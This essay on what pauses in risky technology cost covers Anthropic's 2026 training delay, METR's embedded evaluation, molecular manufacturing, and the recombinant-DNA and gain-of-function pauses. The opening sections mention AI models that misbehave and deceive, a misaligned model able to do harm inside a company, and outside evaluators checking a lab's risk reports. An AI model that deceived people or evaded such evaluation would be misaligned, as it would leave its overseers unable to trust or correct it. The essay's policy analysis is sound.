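An open letter in March 2023 had already asked laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense back then", because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study the dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers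 can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

This argument is reasonable for research on *alignment*, the attempt to make models pursue the aims and values that people want them to. It is less convincing for other precautions. A company can protect its models from thieves, governments can write laws and evaluators can train staff without a more capable model to study. The Asilomar biologists used their pause largely to write rules, before anyone knew whether the organisms they feared could exist. Amodei says that slowing down now would give the public time to deliberate, and a pause in 2023 would have done so too. His account also suits Anthropic, because it implies that hardly anything was lost by moving fast in the years when the company was catching up.

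In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objected to Amodei making that argument. He pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown might benefit a company in that position by making it harder for rivals to overtake it. That would not explain why Anthropic would slow down alone, as it said it had done two months later.

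### Letting outsiders in

Until recently, outside experts often tested a model only once it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do serious harm inside a company months before customers see it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing seems right.

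In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would show the evidence to outsiders, who would tell the public what they concluded. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that it cannot veto publication.

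METR's first big report from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November. Its staff had been working there since 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised its staff. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase in speed, perhaps 80 percent.

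Anthropic wanted all AI developers to slow down, but it was speeding up itself. Amodei had said as much in September, and now outside evaluators at METR had put a number on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is close to its reason for not publishing capabilities research in 2023, though a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets could give the same reason.

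The evaluators could also check Anthropic's risk reports, which assess how dangerous its models are. In the August 2026 report, the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. It included the line "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", which Brinsa (2026) quotes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

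In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The public report's wording may have been accurate, but it left out this important doubt, and people who read only that report would have had little chance of noticing it.

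SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had predicted that the arrangement would not work. Gyges argued that METR had too few staff, that some had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might not be allowed to audit the company. Gyges's main objection was that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. METR's criticism of the August report suggests that friendship did not keep it quiet, but does not answer the objection about authority. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei gave as a precedent, have legal authority, whereas METR can tell the public about problems only as long as Anthropic gives it access.

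### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in the second essay that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

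Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff had also left model-building teams to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that Anthropic was replacing other companies' software with its own code to make theft harder. OpenAI announced a similar delay a few hours after Anthropic did.

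The essay also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. The law would also require a company that finished a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself.

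| When | What Anthropic held back | For how long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| From spring 2022 | Release of the first Claude | About a year | Safety research with the model |
| From February 2026 | General release of Mythos-class models | About four months | Use by cyber-defence partners |
| From November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Other research and development |
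| After each model that advances the frontier | Use of the model to build more capable ones | 14 days, as an experiment | Other uses of the model |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", arguing that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over a US rival, and between a ninth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

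In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the median effect of the delay was only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Anthropic was continuing its research, so its staff could presumably improve their methods and start in January with a better plan. On these figures, the company would make up more than nine-tenths of the lost time.

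Both men could be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead without postponing the technology much. If a rival were only a month behind, for example, a six-week wait might mainly change which company reached the next stage first.

Lifland expected the 14-day rule to have more effect than the pretraining delay, because the rule slows each new model's contribution to the next, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. He estimated that if Anthropic followed the rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty.

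Investors did not seem to think Anthropic had made a great sacrifice. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). They may have thought the delay was trivial, or that a reputation for caution was worth more than six weeks. The delay also looks modest next to the size of the business. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, which Amodei called ordinary business that predated his call for pacing.

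One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause might be "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Embedded evaluators could settle this if they see the training schedule and Anthropic lets them describe it, but a press release cannot. The transfer of staff would be harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle, especially if those people are still working on safety a year later.

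Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but disagreed with Amodei about how much time safety needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would have to wait for the benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

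## The view that difficulty and rivalry set the pace, whatever founders say

Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive with or without Anthropic. A sceptic would say the same about most technologies and their founders. On this view, a technology arrives once it is scientifically feasible and somebody can pay for it, and rivalry between companies and states usually makes somebody willing to pay.

Molecular manufacturing is a good test because the technology never arrived, and either fear or difficulty could explain why.

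### Inventions that came twice

The main general evidence for the sceptical view is that inventors often reach the same result independently. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray got to the patent office. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented the jet engine in the 1930s. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both filed patents for integrated circuits in 1959. If either inventor in any of these pairs had lost his nerve, the invention would probably have arrived at about the same time.

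In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in which people independently made the same invention or discovery. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies were invented nearly simultaneously by two or more teams working independently. But Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of examples shows only that such coincidences happen. Measuring how often they happen also requires counting the inventions that were made only once.

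Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, tried to count how many of about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 had been pursued independently by more than one inventor. For 105 of them he found more than one serious attempt or workable description, and for 72 at least two inventors succeeded or came close. He tried to exclude cases of copying, such as Thomas Hancock's working out how to vulcanise rubber only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Potter admits that it was often hard to tell whether inventors had worked independently.

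The rate is much lower for ordinary research, where Clancy estimates that 2 to 3 percent of scientific papers report something that another team is discovering at the same time. If a scientist dropped a project and the chance of someone else publishing the result stayed at 2 to 3 percent a year, there would be a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody had published it after 20 years. For an idea that everyone can see is important, the annual chance might be more like 10 percent, which would reduce the chance of it remaining unpublished for 20 years to 12 percent.

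This evidence suggests that an important field can usually advance without any particular inventor. It is weaker evidence about warnings, because a warning can deter every inventor and funder at once. Potter's list also contains only inventions that succeeded, so it omits anything that fear stopped everyone from working on.

The main tools for handling single atoms arrived without Drexler's help. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer applied for a patent on the scanning tunnelling microscope in September 1980, before Drexler had published anything on the subject. The microscope reveals individual atoms by moving a sharp needle over a surface and measuring the tiny electric current between them. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer reported using one to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. For *Apostolic Succession* (2005), Toumey asked several pioneers whether Drexler had influenced them. Rohrer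 said that Drexler had not influenced his work, and Eigler said that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions wrong at best. One exception was the protein designer Carl Pabo, who called Drexler's 1981 paper a key source of his motivation.

However, very few people used these tools to work towards an assembler. *Engines of Creation* had argued in 1986 that assemblers would be enormously important, so by Clancy's reasoning many teams should have tried to build one. Either most scientists did not believe Drexler or something else put them off.

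### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random, choosing ingredients and conditions that make the reaction they want the most likely. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tiny arm and press it against a chosen spot on the object it is building. Drexler calls this *mechanosynthesis*.

In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, Smalley made two objections to molecular assemblers. Several atoms move during a chemical reaction, and he thought an assembler would need a separate finger to control each one. The fingers, made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

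In the letters that Baum introduced in December 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, do precise chemistry without them. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours.

Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes work in water, and that biology cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that worked without water, he argued, would need chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring the molecules together, and keeping them apart until then would prevent most unwanted reactions. If one arrangement gave the wrong product, engineers could change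 the arrangement or make something else.

Smalley made his best objection in his last letter. He accepted that a robot arm could push two molecules together and get a reaction, but he thought it would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that the reliable reactions could be "anything but a very, very short list".

The published exchange ended with neither man persuaded. Drexler had shown that Smalley's argument about fingers did not address what Drexler had proposed. But neither man could show from general principles how many reactions were reliable, and someone would have to test the reactions to find out.

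### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review. The 2003 nanotechnology act required one only for self-assembly, but the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) also covered more ambitious kinds of manufacturing.

The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and for moderately complex devices. Its weakness is that even when each joint between two parts is very reliable, the chance of at least one fault grows with the number of parts, and simple self-assembly cannot correct faults.

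The committee gave Drexler's proposal about four pages. It wrote that the technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, and it identified no specific errors in his calculations. It compared this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets. But it noted that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

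The committee suggested that researchers pick out the basic experimental steps most critical to the long-term goal and design "proof-of-principle" studies that would be useful immediately if they worked. It did not prescribe particular experiments, but recommended funding people who could produce demonstrations linked to the theory.

Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis around 2009 that no federal money had gone even to these exploratory experiments, fifty years after the lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman that Drexler saw as the origin of the field. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* cast doubt on whether money was the real obstacle. It noted that Philip Moriarty, a physicist in Britain, had found funding for such experiments, and that Singularity University, which taught people about technologies like Drexler's, had found backers during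 a financial crisis.

This is a reasonable criticism of Drexler's wealthy supporters, but it does not explain why the government ignored its own advisers. The cost was not prohibitive. Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. That is $15 million a year, about 1 percent of the 2015 federal nanotechnology budget.

### Countries without the quarrel

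In comments below Keiper's article, Jones estimated that the United States did only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology work. He said the American quarrel was irrelevant in Europe and places like China, Korea and Japan, where researchers were "simply pressing on where the technology leads them". Researchers there did not build an assembler either. If American fears had been the main obstacle, we might expect researchers elsewhere to have got further.

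Rivalry between states strengthens this point. Any government that believed Drexler's talk of unilateral disarmament had an urgent reason to start developing assemblers, but none is known to have launched a programme on anything like that scale. Their advisers probably thought assemblers were impossible or very far off.

But the American dispute had some influence abroad. In a 2004 report, Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy found that the relevant pages cited only the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Drexler and Phoenix, and a Harvard chemist's opinion. British officials who trusted the Royal Society were therefore relying partly on the American dispute.

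Researchers did learn to place atoms when they had another reason to. The National Research Council committee noted that scientists associated with an Australian quantum computing project had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon by 2004. In 2000 another group used a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Jones thought that the American initiative had probably funded some of the work with these microscopes, but that the approach had proved harder and less useful than people expected.

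A technology can be delayed if the steps towards it have little use of their own, even if each step is possible. Chipmakers could sell each generation of finer circuits, and the committee calculated that continuing to halve the smallest features about every five years would bring them to atomic dimensions in roughly 40 years. Someone working towards an assembler might have nothing to sell until it was finished.

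### What private money achieved

CBN Nano Technologies gives some idea of how difficult the work is when politics matters less. According to nextbigfuture, it grew out of Nanofactory Inc., a secretive start-up that was hiring its second employee in 2009, and became a subsidiary of the Canadian Bank Note Company around 2017. It had little need to reassure Congress or the public. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who co-wrote its 2026 papers, had worked on the theory for more than two decades, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*.

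The company turned the usual microscope upside down. Tall molecules stand on a flat silicon surface, and a silicon chip with a flat tip hangs above them. Each molecule serves as both the microscope's needle and a tool for building on the chip. It stands on three legs and carries a pair of carbon atoms attached to a germanium atom, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. Cowie and colleagues describe how they transfer the carbon:

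1. They start with a hydrogen-covered building site and remove two hydrogen atoms, which leaves two reactive spots.
2. They knock the iodine cap off a tool molecule with a voltage, away from the site.
3. They line up the site with the tool, switch off the voltage and bring the two together. If nothing happens, they try again, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time.
4. The carbon pair bonds to the silicon. As they pull the chip away, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the pair stays on the chip.
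5. They move to a fresh tool molecule for the next pair.

In this method, the problem of sticky fingers depends on which bond breaks first. After the third step, the carbon pair is bonded to both the tool and the chip. The strengths of these bonds differ by less than 1 percent, according to calculations in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*. On bare silicon, the tool deposited its carbon only slightly more than half the time and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Preparing the site with hydrogen made the transfer much more reliable.

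The chemists also designed a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. This tool never left its carbon behind.

| Operation | Successes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attach a carbon pair to bare silicon | 107 | 197 |
| Attach a carbon pair to a prepared site | 184 | 197 |
| Lengthen one of two neighbouring pairs into a four-atom chain | 45 | 49 |
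| Lengthen the other pair as well | 27 | 32 |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 | 163 |

Future Timeline (2026) suggests that the method avoids the sceptics' objection because the carbon starts out as part of the tool, which therefore never has to pick up and release a loose atom. Drexler was right that such reactions do not need a finger for every atom, but Smalley was right that pushing molecules together is not enough, since the outcome depended on a single atom in the tool and on careful preparation of the surface. The company has also demonstrated only a short list of reactions so far: removing hydrogen and silicon atoms, attaching carbon pairs, and lengthening those pairs into chains.

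Reliability is also a problem. If each placement works 93 percent of the time and nobody can repair a mistake, nine placements in a row, enough for the company's largest carbon pattern, would all succeed about half the time. A hundred would all succeed less than once in a thousand tries. The company can remove some stray silicon atoms, which it calls a preliminary form of error correction, but Drexler expected reactions as reliable as the switches in a computer.

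### The softer route

Drexler has put more hope in an approach that starts with biological molecules. His 1981 paper was about designing proteins, and he later took a strong interest in DNA nanotechnology. In DNA origami, for example, researchers design strands of DNA that fold into a chosen shape. Drexler would use such molecules to build simple machines, and those machines to build harder and more capable ones. Jones also prefers the biological route, but he doubts that it can lead to Drexler's hard machinery.

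DNA folding and protein design are making progress. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an online digest, lists new rules for folding DNA faster and with higher yields. It also lists a new company, Skape Bio, that plans to commercialise small designed proteins that bind to receptors, which cells use to detect signals. Such work can pay for itself long before anyone uses it to build a factory, so its success fits the sceptical view well.

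The warnings may still have had an effect, because researchers could do related work while avoiding Drexler's name. Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard told Toumey that he had spent a huge amount of energy over about 15 years distancing himself from Drexler. He had named his group "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word "nanotechnology". He blamed both the hype and the "angst" that Drexler's claims had caused, so exaggerated hopes may have done as much damage as fear.

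### How much difficulty explains

Difficulty better explains why nobody has an assembler in 2026. A company with patient backers, sympathetic experts and no need for public approval took about 17 years to place 18 carbon atoms in a pattern. More money would presumably have helped, but it is hard to believe it would have produced a desktop factory. Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a risky or transformative version of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other experts Open Philanthropy interviewed expected it to take longer.

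Fear can explain part of the delay in starting the experiments. If the government had started a similar project in 2004, just after the nanotechnology act, and it had moved at the same pace as the private one under way by 2009, the results of 2026 would have come about five years earlier, or sooner with several competing teams. Fear was not the only cause of that delay, since dislike of speculation and competition for grants also kept funding away.

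The lack of funding also kept researchers from learning how difficult mechanosynthesis was. Officials could decline to pay because nobody had shown that it worked, but researchers needed money for experiments to show whether it worked or how badly it failed. The absence of experimental results in 2006 was therefore poor evidence for either side. A modest programme might have shown years earlier that a carbon pair on bare silicon comes off the tool only about half the time, and researchers could then have found a remedy or given up. The political quarrel probably delayed this knowledge more than it delayed a working factory.

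The sceptical view is less convincing about what would have happened without Drexler and his followers. Other people invented the microscopes and would have improved them anyway, but the 2026 experiments grew partly out of decades of theory by people who took Drexler's proposal seriously when most chemists did not. Without the founding community, somebody might still have placed carbon atoms this way, but there is little sign that anyone else was about to do so.

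## How much time do pauses cost? Gain-of-function research and the gene-splicing rules

Nobody has built an assembler, so it is impossible to say exactly how late one is. Pauses in biology are easier to measure, because their dates are known and many researchers later did the experiments they had postponed. Since 1974, biologists have twice stopped some of their own work for fear of what it might release, and the US government has twice stopped funding such work.

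### Waiting to splice genes

The moratorium on recombinant DNA lasted seven months, but hardly any line of research was delayed by exactly that long. Biologists could keep joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids throughout, so some work lost no time. Researchers who wanted to put tumour virus DNA into bacteria lost far more, because they had to wait for the Asilomar conference and then many needed a high-containment laboratory they did not have.

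Estimates of the delay can therefore differ widely. The delay is seven months if we count only the moratorium, 23 months if we count from Berg's letter to the NIH guidelines of June 1976, and almost four and a half years if we count from the letter until the NIH began to relax those guidelines. Fredrickson's "five years" of hearings and recriminations refers to the political dispute, and laboratories kept working through most of it. Even 23 months is too high for molecular biology as a whole, because a scientist who could not do one experiment usually did another.

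### The race for insulin

Human insulin is a better test because several teams had the same goal and the rules affected them differently. The main competitors were Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, and Genentech.

Gilbert's group planned to copy the insulin gene from human tissue. Under the NIH guidelines, this work required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, which Harvard did not have. In September 1978 the group flew to England to use one at Porton Down, a British military research centre.

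Genentech did not need a P4 laboratory because its partners at the City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, built the insulin gene from chemicals. This was practical because insulin consists of two short chains of 21 and 30 amino acids. A synthetic gene could not carry the hidden viruses that the NIH feared in human tissue, and the strict rules did not apply to it.

Genentech announced its success on 6 September, about when Gilbert's Harvard group was starting work in England. After several weeks at Porton Down, the group discovered that rat DNA had contaminated its samples and that it had copied the rat gene it already had.

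The rules clearly made things harder for Harvard. A team working at home could have thrown away the contaminated samples and started again the following week, but the Harvard team was using a borrowed laboratory on another continent. It is much less clear that the rules delayed insulin. The San Francisco group had copied the rat gene by the spring of 1977, and without the rules it or Harvard might have gone straight on to the human gene and finished up to a year before Genentech. But they might also have had the same trouble with contamination. Either way, another four years passed before regulators approved the drug, most of it spent on manufacturing and testing.

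In 1977 the San Francisco group broke the NIH rules by using a plasmid the agency had not yet certified. It destroyed the material, repeated the work with an approved plasmid and still announced its result that May. Complying therefore delayed the group by weeks or a few months.

If the rules affected the development of insulin at all, they probably changed who made it first and by what method. They redirected the work rather than stopping it because they left a safer route open. A ban on making human insulin in bacteria by any method would have delayed it much longer.

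### The case for making a virus worse

Virologists who do gain-of-function research usually fear natural pandemics. By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so easily. If it needed only a few mutations, governments had good reason to stockpile vaccines and monitor poultry for those mutations.

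Two laboratories, one under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other under Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The NIH had funded the work. CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research* reports that the agency later defended such studies on the grounds that they help to assess the pandemic potential of new pathogens and to prepare for them.

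Marc Lipsitch doubted that the results would be much use. He had noticed that a drug-resistant flu virus that had swept the world a few years earlier carried a mutation virologists had already studied. The mutation had crippled a common strain in the laboratory, but it became an advantage as that strain evolved in nature. According to Undark, Lipsitch concluded that laboratory findings about flu might be obsolete or misleading by the time they appeared. If he was right, losing a year of research does not necessarily delay preparation for a pandemic by a year, so it is hard to estimate from the research time lost to a pause how many lives would be lost.

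The two papers alarmed officials before publication. One foreign government considered a draft too dangerous to send by post or email. The US advisory board on biosecurity first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed, then voted in 2012 to publish both in full. Michael Imperiale, who voted for publication, remembers wondering afterwards, "what if something bad does happen?"

### A pause the virologists chose

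In January 2012, while the board was still deliberating, about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible. They wanted to give governments time to discuss the research.

H5N1 researchers stopped their transmission experiments for a year but carried on with other work on the virus. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* describes this more broadly as "a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research". When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, they said that laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories abroad, should wait until the US government had set its conditions.

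The pause therefore directly delayed one kind of experiment by about a year in a few laboratories. The two disputed studies were already finished and came out in the middle of the pause.

### A pause the government imposed

The second stop was longer and broader. In the summer of 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) potentially exposed dozens of its own staff to anthrax and accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. Someone also found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room at the NIH. Amid these incidents, Lipsitch and about 20 others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a formal assessment of risks and benefits. Some had wanted to ask for a moratorium, but others thought that went too far.

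On 17 October the government went further than their statement had. It stopped new funding for research that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It also asked researchers to pause such work already under way. Greenfieldboyce (2014) reports that Kawaoka agreed to start no new projects and to consult the NIH about current experiments.

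The NIH first notified the holders of 18 grants or contracts at 14 institutions. When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins, then the agency's director, said it had covered 21 projects, ten of which had received exemptions. Five of the exempted projects were on flu and five on MERS. Exemptions made sense partly because the pause covered work with obvious medical uses. To test a drug in mice, for example, researchers may first need a version of the virus that makes mice ill.

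If the other 11 projects did nothing for the full 38 months, they lost about 35 project-years in total, plus whatever time the exempted projects lost while waiting for an answer. The true figure could be lower, because researchers could change their plans and do the permitted parts. But some projects remained stopped after the pause officially ended. *Science* reported in February 2019 that a new federal review committee had approved flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, so the best-known work in the dispute waited more than four years.

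### Counting papers

Another way to look for time lost to pauses is to count publications. For *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used machine learning to search PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and had subject experts review the results. They found about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022. Researchers with US affiliations contributed to about half of them.

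The search covered much more than the disputed experiments. It also included loss-of-function research, which weakens a pathogen and is one way of making vaccines, and it found more papers on loss of function than on gain of function. The authors grouped the two because researchers use the same procedures for both and often do both in the same study. They add that researchers cannot always predict which result they will get, since a change meant to weaken a virus may strengthen it. About 24 percent of the papers related to vaccine development.

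A count like this can show how many people a loosely worded rule might affect, but it is a poor way to measure the effect of the 2014 pause. Seven thousand papers in 22 and a half years is about 310 a year, or roughly 1,000 during the 38 months of the pause. If each of the 11 stopped projects would have produced two papers a year, the pause would have removed about 70 papers, or 7 percent of those 1,000. The loss would have been spread over several years, because papers appear long after the experiments. A research field's output can easily change by that much for other reasons.

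The US share of about half is for the whole period, so it also does not show whether any work moved abroad after 2014. It does show that a rule tied to US funding leaves a large amount of research untouched. How much is uncertain, because American agencies also fund laboratories in other countries, including Fouchier's.

### What virologists say it cost

Most of the evidence for wider damage comes from the virologists themselves. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois told Undark that the NIH held up one of his grants for a few months even though he was working with a low-risk strain. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu and suspects that reviewers misunderstood the research.

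Seema Lakdawala cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her laboratory in Pittsburgh in 2015. Two years later she received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses. University safety officers decided the viruses were subject to special regulations and brought the police to confiscate them, and then the FBI called. She hired a lawyer, and by her account the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous. She now avoids such experiments. The university said it had followed the proper procedures.

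These accounts are specific and plausible, and delays of this kind would not show up in the official list of paused projects. But they come from people the rules inconvenienced, and nobody has interviewed a random sample of virologists for comparison. The losses they describe also range from minor, such as a grant that arrives three months late, to possibly permanent, such as a scientist who abandons a subject.

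The review system that replaced the pause in 2017 could be slower than the pause was for some projects. One researcher, who spoke to Undark anonymously, applied to the NIH in February 2022 for money to study mutations in the virus that causes Covid-19. Expert reviewers thought the proposal worth funding, but the NIH insisted on a special review by an anonymous committee. The team spent hundreds of hours on documents that had no template, submitted them in January 2024 and received a rejection that July. One of the committee's reasons was that so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

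Those 29 months are a measured delay, but for only one project. Imperiale later could not tell whether the work was dangerous enough to need the review, but he was sure the review had taken too long. The researcher wondered who would do such experiments if US-funded teams did not, and under what rules. It is reasonable to worry that work will move abroad, but this worry is not evidence that any has moved.

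### The 2025 order

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere until the government had a new policy. The order replaced a stricter review policy that the Biden administration had issued a year earlier and that had never taken effect. Reason (2025) describes the order as an attempt to do what the president could do alone, because creating a regulator independent of the department that funds the research would need an act of Congress.

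Two days after the order, the NIH stopped accepting applications for such research, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). On 18 June, NIH (2025) announced that it would terminate certain foreign projects and suspend all others that met the definition. Grantees whose work the agency had not already identified had until 30 June to report it, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

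By July the agency had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. The disease was a surprising target because it spreads slowly, doctors can usually treat it, and few people had mentioned it in the argument over engineered pandemics. In most of the suspended studies, researchers were using common techniques to find out how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or escapes the immune system, and in some they were trying to weaken it.

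The agency's own staff had tried to leave out much of this work by listing the projects that might meet the definition and then removing those they judged safe. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces an NIH statement that the staff had acted "inappropriately" and that the agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that the order added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe. In a letter to the White House, Memoli flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension.

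The replacement policy was due in 2025. It came out in July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for research that meets two conditions. The work must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of life's molecules;
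2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
3. making it resist useful drugs or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle. If it is unclear whether a project meets these conditions, a single federal review body decides, normally within 90 days. Scientists must certify their own proposals, and those who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Work done purely on computers is mostly exempt.

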